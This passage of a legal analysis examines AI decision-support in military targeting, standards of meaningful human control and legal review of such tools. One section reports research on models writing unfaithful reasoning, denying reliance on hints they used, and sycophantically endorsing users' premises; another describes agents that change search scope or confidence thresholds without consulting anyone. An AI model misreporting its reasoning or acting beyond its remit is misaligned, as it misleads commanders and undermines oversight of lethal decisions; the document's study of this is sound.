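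However, a conductor can notice a wrong note because they have the score and hear the whole orchestra. A commander who reads a nomination has no comparable guide to the enemy's behaviour and cannot see the evidence that the tool left out. The comparison also assumes that events move slowly enough for a person to follow. A September 2026 article in War Room predicts that officers in machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI recommendations or change settings without permission, and will have at best an illusion of control. This is a forecast, but dynamic targeting already creates the same pressures.

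Maoz's argument therefore affects the two roles differently. Opacity always makes the monitor's job harder, because it leaves testing as almost the only way to tell a sound method from a lucky one. It matters much less to the person deciding on the attack when that person has another way to learn about the target. The commander in the bridge case could look at the road, see the refugees and reject the plan without knowing anything about the system's calculations. But if the only evidence that a man is a fighter is a pattern in phone records that no human can follow, the commander is in the position Maoz describes, and none of the three comparisons helps.

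### What a model's explanation can and cannot tell a commander

One possible remedy for opacity is to have the system explain itself. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text often does not accurately show how the model reached its answer, but *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on such reasoning, notes that users tend to assume it does.

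Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer by adding a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. They check that the hint changes the answer, then look for any mention of it in the reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The paper also describes silent corrections, where the written steps contain a mistake but the final answer is right, so the model cannot have reached the answer by those steps alone. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints and then gave an answer that depended on one.

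In a headquarters, the hint might be an officer's own opinion, such as "We think this building is their command post. Does the data fit?" The model agrees and cites the officers' phones and the night-time vans. *Opening the Black Box* describes this pattern, known as sycophancy, in which models accept a user's mistaken premise and produce plausible reasons for it. The officer may then count the reply as independent support for a theory that came from the officer.

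*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) connects the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. The reasoning behind a long comparison of conflicting intelligence reports is therefore probably more informative than the reasoning attached to a quick label on a photograph. But *Lie to Me* (2026) stresses that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so nobody can apply a faithfulness rate measured on exam questions to a system used by a targeting staff.

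Even a perfectly faithful explanation would leave most of the legal work undone. Suppose the explanation is "The system nominated this building because enemy officers' phones keep appearing there." The monitor has to find out whether the phone data really caused the software to nominate the building. Even if it did, the commander still has to find out whether enemy officers really keep going there, and what for.

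Either claim can be true without the other. In the bakery case, the explanation could describe the computation accurately even though the officers were only buying bread. Conversely, a model might nominate a building because of an officer's leading question, then justify the choice by pointing to a military radio mast on the roof. That explanation misdescribes the computation. But if the mast is there, anyone with a drone can see it, and it counts as evidence regardless of why the model mentioned it.

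A commander can therefore treat an explanation as a list of unverified claims to check. Zhou and Greipl recommend designing these systems so that users have the means and enough time to compare an output with data from another source. That source has to be independent of the first, because a second program that draws on the same phone records will repeat the mistake about the bakers and make it look better supported.

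*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that chains of thought can leave out important parts of a model's decision without stating anything false. It judges explanations by whether they help someone predict what would change the model's answer. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings brought no improvement by that standard when the researchers tried them on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This is one result on one model, but it suggests that the research Maoz calls for may take a while to help anyone in an operations room.

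Staff can use the method without waiting for that research. They can remove the phone data and run the nomination again, or rephrase the request without the officer's theory. If the system then stops identifying the building as a command post, the commander has learned what the nomination depended on. That still doesn't establish what the building is, and however well the software is explained, the commander still has to weigh the value of destroying the building against the lives of the people inside.

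People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. *Measure What the Machine Does* points out that existing human decision chains are opaque, and that commanders have long relied on slides that reduce hours of confusion to a few bullet points. But a commander can ask the analyst who made the slide what was left out, and the analyst has their own legal duty to help get the answer right.

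### When the software chooses what to look for

That analyst may now be handing much of the search to an AI agent. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, chooses which databases to search or which sensors to redirect, and repeats the process until it reaches a result. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander suspects that a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the video and, without being told to look for blue, finds that three cameras picked up a little of that colour, which matches the hostage's clothes.

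Davidovic thinks this ability undermines human judgement. The agent takes over the initiative by deciding what to look for and when to ask a person for help. It also takes over interpretation by deciding what conflicting reports mean and how to divide the commander's order into smaller tasks. Its memory of earlier operations can alter both. An agent that has seen shade change the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle may accept a lower level of confidence the next time, or send another sensor, without consulting anyone.

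She requires only that human judgement help explain why the attack hit this target and not another. She argues that how the data is selected and interpreted usually explains most of this, so a person who approves the result is reasoning about a subset of evidence that the agent chose. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but not his video alibi. The officer's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

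Davidovic considers whether human judgement elsewhere could make up for this. Developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but she argues that the agent's changing sub-goals and memory put too much distance between the developers' intentions and the outcome. People could also supervise the agent as it works, but she doubts that they could keep up without a second AI system to track it, and they would then be monitoring the agents' performance.

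She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted language-model agents. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, a platform from the US company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors, is built around one. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

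The prosecutor comparison is convincing about the cause of the mistake, but it doesn't fully support Davidovic's conclusion. Police officers have always selected what prosecutors see, and nobody concludes that prosecutors exercise no judgement. A good prosecutor asks whether the suspect has an alibi. Similarly, a commander who asks what else the agent found, opens the video and rejects the target is clearly part of the explanation of what happened. Davidovic's claim that human presence becomes ineffectual "in almost any sense" is too strong for such a case, though it is much more plausible when there are two hundred nominations a day and nobody opens the video.

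A better reason to worry is legal. An analyst who gives the search to an agent still has a planner's duty under Article 57 to verify the target, but no longer does the work that used to fulfil it. The agent has no legal duties. Unless the analyst checks the result, the person who approves the attack has to do all the verification, usually with less time and less knowledge of the sources.

The agent takes over some legal judgement, even if its outputs never mention the law. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl argues that outputs that do not classify anyone's legal status still influence how commanders do so. She gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk, which may mark a disabled civilian as a threat if its developers assumed that everyone walks in much the same way. An agent makes such choices while it works. If it is told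 to find the vehicles threatening a bridge, it has to decide what counts as a threat and which vehicles belong to the enemy, and the second of these is a question of distinction. The commander sees only the result, such as four red icons. The commander keeps more of the proportionality judgement, because someone still has to decide what holding the bridge is worth, although the estimate of civilian harm may also come from the agent.

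An early misinterpretation can affect military operations before anyone catches it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report, which an analyst had used AI to produce, falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and Keating relays that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. The account comes from four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

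Nobody has reported how the analyst used AI, so the case is not evidence about agents in particular. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The case also counts a little against Davidovic, since somebody did stop the operation, though very late.

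Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) sees less of a shift, arguing that human judgement remained central to American targeting in Iran, although AI has changed how that judgement works. Agents could even improve human judgement. Staff could tell one to look for evidence against a nomination, and in a few minutes it might find the bakery's business registration, its flour deliveries and an advertisement for night workers. Using a separate agent for this would be safer, because the one that made the nomination may interpret the new evidence in light of its earlier conclusion.

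Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends instead that governments stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard where it cannot be effective, and put more effort into testing and technical limits. This makes sense as a policy for reducing accidents, because human approval protects nobody if it has no effect on the decision, but it is harder to accept as a legal answer. If Article 57 requires a person's own judgement about each attack, and an agent leaves nobody able to exercise it, better testing does not meet that requirement, and the commander has to find another way to examine the target or call off the attack.

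## Which standard of human involvement to apply

If the law requires a commander's own judgement, a reviewer needs a standard for how much is enough. Diplomats, campaigners and armed forces have argued about this for over a decade, mostly with regard to autonomous weapons. The best-known proposal is "meaningful human control", under which humans must have real influence over a system and its effects. Its supporters disagree about what it requires, and the same targeting tool can pass under one version and fail under another.

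### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on weapons review. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, date the term to the group's 2013 report on British weapon systems. DiNapoli traces the term's use as an international principle to the group's briefing paper for a 2014 UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. In that paper, the group argued that international law and state practice already assumed that people control when, where and how they use weapons, and with what effects.

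Article 36 and other organisations then listed what such control would need. DiNapoli collects four of these lists, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; Article 36; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The table below separates the conditions for informed judgement from those for intervening in a system.

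| Proposal | Informed judgement | Intervention | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area and of any changes there; active thought, with time to consider the target and the likely harm | A means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack | None |
| CNAS, 2015 | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | None | Design, testing and training that ensure effective control |
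| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate information on the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely judgement | Timely action and the potential for timely intervention | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accountability |
| ICRC, 2017 | Enough information on, and understanding of, the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Supervision and the ability to intervene | Predictability; limits on tasks, targets, place, time and movement |

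Only the CNAS list omits a power to intervene. DiNapoli thinks the other three are too narrow because they include one, and points out that at least thirty states already use defensive systems with some autonomy.

His objection matters less for decision support. Users can stop a tool that only advises by ignoring it, so the tool meets a requirement for intervention almost automatically. The power to call off the attack is more important, and Article 57 already requires people to use it. The column on informed judgement therefore matters most for the person in the deciding role. The other two columns mostly describe what a monitor needs, but the ICRC still considers them important. Its working paper for the UN talks treats predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control (ICRC, 2026).

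### The American preference for "judgment"

The United States has repeatedly rejected "control" as the standard. The Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service reports the government's explanation that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to operate it by hand. In 2024 the government told the UN Secretary-General that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

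DiNapoli asks how a state could do that without controlling the machines. He suspects that American officials sometimes take "control" to mean manual control, and argues that their testing, training and oversight already amount to control as other countries use the word.

He is right about much of the practice, but a person can have either control or judgement without the other. An officer may be able to stop any strike without knowing what it will hit, while an analyst whom nobody consults may have worked out that a supposed command post is a bakery. "Judgment" is the better word for decision support, where a person already controls the use of force and the doubt is about how well that person has examined the target. The problem is the word "appropriate", which makes the level of judgement required depend on the circumstances without setting a minimum for any of them.

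### Control spread over a system's life

Under DiNapoli's own test, control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. He applies the test across design and testing, operation, and supervision, which he treats as three codependent phases.

He compares this to a father walking through a park with his four-year-old and a neighbour's child. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has taught her to, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand. Similarly, engineers who have thoroughly shaped and tested a system may be able to give it more freedom later.

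DiNapoli accepts that someone supervising a drone swarm does not control each outcome, just as someone microwaving popcorn cannot control each kernel but can stop the oven if the popcorn starts to burn. The analogy describes the monitoring role well, but the deciding role concerns individual outcomes.

In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco also spreads control over a system's life, but organises it by who makes each judgement. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders limit the system to certain areas, periods or kinds of target. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary. She thinks public debate expects too much of operators, who tire, trust machines too readily and may have less control than anyone else. She advises states to specify who exercises judgement, when and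 where.

That advice suits decision support well. Her low expectations of operators are harder to apply, because she is writing about autonomous weapons, where the operator watches a machine select and engage targets. With decision support, a person still has to decide on the attack. If that person is too tired or rushed to do so, developers' earlier judgements can't replace the decision, and the unit has to change its procedure.

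### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It argues that control implies micromanagement and sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful. Its model is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to favour concealment over speed and to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves the decision partway through.

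Most commanders would probably want an ambulance to behave like this, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a targeting tool. A commander may have limited a search to one village because displaced families are sheltering in the next. A tool that extends the search because the enemy has moved would serve the commander's aim but remove a precaution that protects those families. A human subordinate who exceeded the order could at least answer for doing so. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, on which mission command depends, does not apply to machines, and they accept the commander's confidence in the machine as a substitute.

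The instruction to report back is the part of their proposal that is useful for decision support. A commander could require an AI agent to stop and ask before it searches a new area or uses a new source of data, and this requirement would still apply if the radio link failed.

### One tool under eight standards

Suppose an enemy moves artillery shells across an estuary at night in small boats. Fishermen work the same water and also cross without lights, because gunners on both banks shoot at lights. A tool scores each boat using its radar track and the past movements of the phones on board.

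The developers can't explain individual scores, but they have tested the tool on 3,000 recorded crossings and know its error rates. The commander has limited its use to one stretch of water at night. A duty officer with authority to order strikes has trained on the tool's usual failures. For each boat, she sees a position and a score, and she has ten minutes to decide. She can refuse any nomination and can divert a missile until shortly before it hits. She cannot open the phone records because another agency holds them. A drone with a night camera could reach any boat in five minutes, but the procedure does not require her to send it, and she rarely does.

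| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Fails | A score and a position are far from full awareness of the target area |
| CNAS | Fails | The testing and training are good, but the officer lacks enough information to ensure that a strike is lawful |
| Article 36 | Fails | Nobody can explain a score, so the technology is not transparent |
| ICRC | Probably passes | The tool is predictable, the commander has set limits, and the officer understands the tool and can intervene |
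| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably passes | Trained people decide where to use the tool and whether to strike, and the phrase sets no minimum for what they must know |
| DiNapoli | Probably passes | Tests help people understand the tool's behaviour, and they shape the outcome through limits and refusals |
| Trabucco | No single verdict | Developers, commander and officer all exercise judgement, but nobody has the job of finding out what a boat is carrying |
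| Meaningful human command | Passes | The tool stays within the commander's intent and limits |

Most of these standards were meant for weapons, so their supporters might dispute some of the verdicts. The tool passes the ICRC's list because the list requires information about the system and its surroundings, not about the individual target. The ICRC would certainly add that the ordinary rules on attack still apply. DiNapoli warns against officers who press a button by reflex, and the officer in this case comes close to doing so. But he lets more involvement in one phase make up for less in another, so the tool could still pass if it were tested thoroughly.

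One night the tool scores a boat carrying four brothers and their nets at 88, and the officer orders a strike without sending the drone. She had a feasible way to verify the target and did not use it, so she has breached Article 57 whichever standards the tool passes. The next night another boat scores 88. She sends the drone first, and its camera shows men stacking shells. A strike on this boat may well be lawful, although the tool is unchanged and still opaque.

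Of these tests, CNAS's requirement of enough information to ensure lawfulness is closest to the legal question because it covers the particular target. A reviewer should apply it to the person in the deciding role, and use the ICRC's limits and DiNapoli's emphasis on testing to assess the monitoring. In this case, adding one sentence to the procedure that requires the officer to send the drone could change the result under CNAS's test from fail to pass. Article 36 would still require an explanation of the score.

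### What binds an armed force now

The rules on attack, including the duty to verify a target, already bind armed forces through Additional Protocol I or customary law. They apply equally whether a strike began with software or with a scout. None of the eight standards is itself a rule of international law, although the American phrase binds the Pentagon as internal policy. Liu and Xu likewise say that meaningful human control is not yet part of humanitarian law.

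Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives human control a little more legal weight. She calls an explicit commitment to it a soft legal norm, meaning a principle that states endorse without being legally bound by it. She thinks human control also has an implicit basis in binding law, because that law must be able to hold someone accountable.

Bode's examples are political commitments. The UN expert group's 2019 guiding principles mention the quality of "human-machine interaction", but only for autonomous weapons. The Call to Action from the 2023 REAIM summit on responsible military AI in The Hague supports human oversight of AI systems. A US-led political declaration from the same year calls for senior officials to "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI. The last two are broad enough to cover decision support,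 but the passages Bode quotes do not require anyone to examine a particular target. A general could arguably fulfil the commitment to oversight by senior officials by carefully reviewing a targeting programme every few months, without examining any individual target.

Some campaigners want a standard that goes further than existing law. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, warns that a growing focus on legal compliance risks playing down the broader importance of human control. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous drone that follows enemy fighters through a crowded street and fires when fewer civilians are nearby, although one block later there would have been none. He thinks the drone obeyed the law but that a human might have waited.

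The example is weaker than he suggests, because waiting one block looks like a feasible precaution, which Article 57 already requires. But his general point holds. A commander may spare a lawful target out of mercy, which the law permits but does not require. A legal reviewer can welcome a procedure that leaves room for mercy, but shouldn't report the lack of one as a breach.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

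States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group's mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in something weaker.

Hepworth and colleagues note that the group had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise includes both disputed nouns but brings back "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reports that early in 2026 a few participants wanted firmer wording, so that people would always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

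By September 2026 the group had agreed on a set of elements and, according to a United Nations transcript, adopted its final report by consensus. The ICRC considered the elements a strong enough basis for negotiations, though it wanted further prohibitions. In November the treaty's Seventh Review Conference failed to agree on what the ICRC (2026) called "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported that level of support halfway through the conference, but the convention's members decide by consensus.

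Even a successful negotiation would probably not have covered the estuary tool, because the mandate concerned lethal autonomous weapons and the tool cannot fire a weapon. DiNapoli observes that international discussions have paid little attention to target nomination. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) lists AI in targeting among the trends that could erode existing legal limits, but the new rules it calls for there are about autonomous weapons.

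The UN's discussions of military AI have a wider scope. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024, though such resolutions do not bind states. Four days after the November statement, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). That broad wording could include a targeting tool, but it is an appeal to states and creates no duty. At the end of 2026, decision support fell under the general rules on attack and some broad political commitments, with no binding international text of its own.

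Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls the international discussions "broadly permissive" and urges states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they agree on rules. Those rules would prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose which targeting functions they use, and let people refuse the military use of their personal data. The group argues that hypothetical benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm in recent wars, where it sees more attacks and little human evaluation.

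A complete halt would also remove tools that help staff avoid mistakes, and armed forces that already rely on these tools are unlikely to agree to a halt. The rule about the primary basis is more promising. On the estuary, the score was the only basis for the strike on the brothers, while the drone's pictures were the main basis for the strike on the men with the shells.

### Whether the standard is too vague to use

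Critics of meaningful human control say that nobody can follow the standard because its content isn't settled. DiNapoli cites the lawyer Brian Cox, who considers it too imprecise, and Liu and Xu report that its unclear scope hinders its use in legislation and policy.

DiNapoli thinks the flexibility is a strength. He quotes another lawyer, Charlie Trumbull, who points out that humanitarian law already relies on loose terms such as "all feasible precautions", and that states can clarify them through practice. DiNapoli also compares the standard to the reasonable person in negligence law, an imaginary careful person against whom courts measure a defendant's conduct.

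Meaningful human control is only partly comparable to feasible precautions. "Feasible" leaves open how much an attacker must do, but Article 57 specifies the purpose of the effort, such as verifying the target or choosing a less harmful weapon. Britain and several other states have also declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. Two lawyers could disagree about many borderline cases and still agree that the officer on the estuary could have sent the drone. To decide whether her control was meaningful, they would first have to choose a definition, and different definitions could lead to opposite answers.

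Judges have applied the reasonable person standard to thousands of accidents and published their reasons, so a driver's lawyer can find out what it requires on an icy road. Few targeting decisions reach a court, and armed forces keep most of the files secret.

Bode's research also gives little reason to expect state practice to produce a good definition. She reports that 89 states operate air defence systems. Since the 1960s, designers have made the operator's role in these systems smaller and more complex, often leaving a few seconds to decide whether to authorise force. In her view, these practices have already shaped what states accept as adequate control. If state practice sets the standard for "meaningful" control, giving an officer a score and ten minutes to decide may come to seem more than sufficient.

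Vague terms also make it easier for suppliers to change how they describe their products. Bode reports that the Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 attack drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performs the drone's missions.

Still, the definitions have more in common than the critics suggest. Hepworth and colleagues draw on two earlier reviews to identify four recurring elements: users with the training and information to make sound decisions, the means and time to intervene, thorough design and testing, and a system of accountability. An armed force can turn these into specific instructions for each tool without waiting for a treaty. For the estuary, one instruction might be: "Before ordering a strike, look at the boat through a camera or get a report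 from a source that does not use the phone data. If you can do neither, refuse the target." An officer can follow that instruction during a night shift, and an investigator can later check whether she did.

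## Deciding whether a decision-support tool needs legal review

Before an armed force can write an instruction like the one for the estuary, somebody has to examine the tool and learn what its scores leave out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires an examination of this kind, called a legal review, in which states assess before use whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Software that only gives advice doesn't obviously belong to any of those three categories, so a lawyer must first decide whether the duty applies.

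### What the duty involves

The duty begins long before anyone uses the tool, because it covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new item. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that these stages need different amounts of review. A light review is enough while a state is only exploring an idea. A closer review is needed during development, and the check before the item enters service can be short if the earlier reviews went well. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty applies as soon as the state decides that the software would also be useful in war.

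The reviewer checks the item's normal or expected use against every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. She doesn't have to consider every possible misuse. If the expected use would always be unlawful, the item can't enter service. If it would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the state has to restrict the item's use. For a tool that searches a whole city's phone records, the reviewer may also have to consider the right to privacy, though lawyers still dispute how far that right applies abroad in wartime.

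A state that buys a tool must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's conclusions. Britain reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. Two allies that buy the same targeting software may reach different conclusions because they have joined different treaties or plan to use the software differently.

Article 36 lets states choose who conducts the review. Some have standing committees, but an official or even a commander with a legal adviser could do it. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, most of the experts thought that advice from a legal adviser could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because an adviser in the field may be unable to reach the engineers and may not know all the relevant law.

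### Which states it binds

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are party to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, so they would have the same duty only if it were also customary law. Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

The argument for a customary duty relies on the number of parties and on history, since states agreed to a form of review in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside to show that they would follow its rules anyway. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, and it gives extra weight to what non-parties do. Buchan found only two non-parties that carry out reviews, Israel and the United States. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law".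 Israel has praised reviews as the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them obligatory.

The parties' record gives the argument little support. Fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal. The real figure may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret, but even if it were three times as high, most parties would still be ignoring the duty.

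Another argument starts from Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC derives a duty of review from it. Buchan accepts a narrower duty, under which a state must check a new weapon, means or method before fielding it, but only against humanitarian law and not from the first study onwards. Article 1 does not contain the words "weapon, means or method", so a state could not avoid this narrower duty just by showing that its decision-support software is none of these. But Article 1 gives a reviewer no procedure to follow.

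### Weapon, means or method

The Protocol's drafters left all three terms undefined. Lawyers generally understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Many states also review weapon systems, so their review of a missile includes the sensor that guides it. The Netherlands and Switzerland ask whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon. Buchan applies this idea to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which detects a rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor. He treats all of it as one weapon system because an unbroken chain connects identifying the target to engaging it.

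A means of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. A method of warfare is a force's settled practice for using a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones, rather than the tactics one unit chooses on a particular day.

Buchan classifies targeting-support tools as means of warfare. He borrows a test that other researchers proposed for surveillance systems, under which a system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. By this test, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings to attack, are means of warfare. He thinks this is true even though officers make the final decision. He does not count software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

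The surveillance test is broader than the definition it is supposed to apply. Wind affects where a bomb falls, so a weather forecast is information used in targeting, but few people would submit forecasting software for legal review. Buchan's exemption for maps is also harder to defend than he suggests. A terrain map becomes part of targeting if staff use it to work out which houses a bomb's fragments could reach. "Direct impact" is a better guide, although the reviewer still has to decide how direct the impact must be.

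Klaudia Klonowska, another international lawyer, reaches review mainly through the word "method". By Buchan's account, she implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare but concludes that what matters is that they are at least methods. She proposes four criteria for anything that is not plainly a weapon, and an item that meets all of them should not enter use until someone has carefully examined its legality:

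- It poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

Buchan and Klonowska would both send a tool that ranks targets to review, but whether the tool is called a "means" or a "method" can change what the reviewer examines. For a means, the reviewer would naturally examine the product, including its data, error rates and screen layout. For a method, she also has to find out how many nominations an analyst handles in an hour, what the analyst checks and what happens to a target after somebody rejects it. Much of the danger of decision support comes from how people rely on it, so a reviewer who examines only the product will miss much of that danger.

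One objection to Klonowska's approach is that a method is a way of using a weapon or means, so if the software is neither, it is unclear what it could be a method of using. A possible answer comes from the ICRC, which, according to Blanchard and Bruun, regards decision-support systems built into weapon platforms as means, and those that influence how weapons are used as methods. On that view, the missile is the weapon, and the ranker is part of how the force uses it.

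Blanchard and Bruun observe that states and experts have not yet systematically addressed whether decision-support tools need legal review, and that the doubt is greatest for components such as critical software. A government lawyer can defend the view that advisory software needs no review, but that view is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, "weapon, means or method". The drafters would have had little reason to include "means or method" if it added nothing to "weapon".

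### What the United States reviews

The Pentagon's law of war manual requires legal review of "weapons or weapon systems". As Buchan points out, the United States does not review means and methods more generally, so the definition of a weapon system matters more there than elsewhere. A 1979 Army regulation, since revised, limited the definition to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. A tool that ranks buildings as targets has no such direct effect, so it would not need review under that definition, even if every strike in a campaign began with its list.

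The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not close this gap. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's definition of semi-autonomous systems as those that can "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software that only recommends a target does not engage anything, so it falls outside both categories. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines, and manually guided munitions.

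A lawyer shouldn't treat the directive's scope as the scope of legal review, because even a weapon with no autonomy, such as a new rifle, needs a review.

The directive may have changed during 2026. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. On 5 June the White House ordered the Pentagon, in national security memorandum NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In late July Just Security described the update as pending, and the deadline passed on 3 September. A lawyer relying on the 2023 text should first confirm that it is still in force.

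CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes using the update to bring targeting software within the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The new definition would cover any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover software that runs a whole attack, but not a tool whose nominations an officer approves one by one. Elsewhere, the paper describes the scope as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include almost any targeting tool. The Pentagon would have to choose between these versions. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans operations or proposes courses of action falls under the existing categories.

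Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, propose a much wider definition for export controls and disclosure rules. They count an AI system as weaponised if someone intends it to cause harm or it is immediately capable of doing so, and they include systems that "materially facilitate" harm. A target ranker would clearly qualify, but so could good supply software, because the definition also covers systems that create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict". The definition might help a government decide what to export, but it would have weapons lawyers reviewing far too many systems.

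American tools that don't get legal review still fall under the Pentagon's general AI guidelines, but these are a weak substitute. A congressional watchdog published a report on military AI projects in October 2026, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) relays officials' view that the projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

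### How a chain of tools can escape review

In 2020, the US Army tested a chain of targeting software in a desert exercise called Project Convergence. It used an early stand-in for TITAN, a ground station that receives data from satellites and other sensors. Prometheus searches the data for possible targets, and FIRESTORM then recommends which weapon should attack each one. People approved the attack before a weapon fired.

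A lawyer who reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and who considers these tools one at a time, would exempt all three because none of them injures anyone. TITAN collects data, Prometheus labels images and FIRESTORM compares the positions and ranges of guns. The howitzer does injure people, but other lawyers would have reviewed it years earlier. They would have looked at the accuracy of its shells and the wounds these cause, with no reason to ask where the crew would get its coordinates. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but nobody would have examined how a few pixels in a satellite image can become a recommendation to fire.

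Mistakes can also arise when one tool passes information to another. For example, software like Prometheus might mark a grain silo as a possible missile launcher, with a score of 55. If the next tool has no field for scores, it would receive the silo simply as a launcher and recommend the nearest howitzer. The officer would see a launcher, a gun and a flight time of forty seconds. Both programs would have worked as designed, and separate reviews could have passed both.

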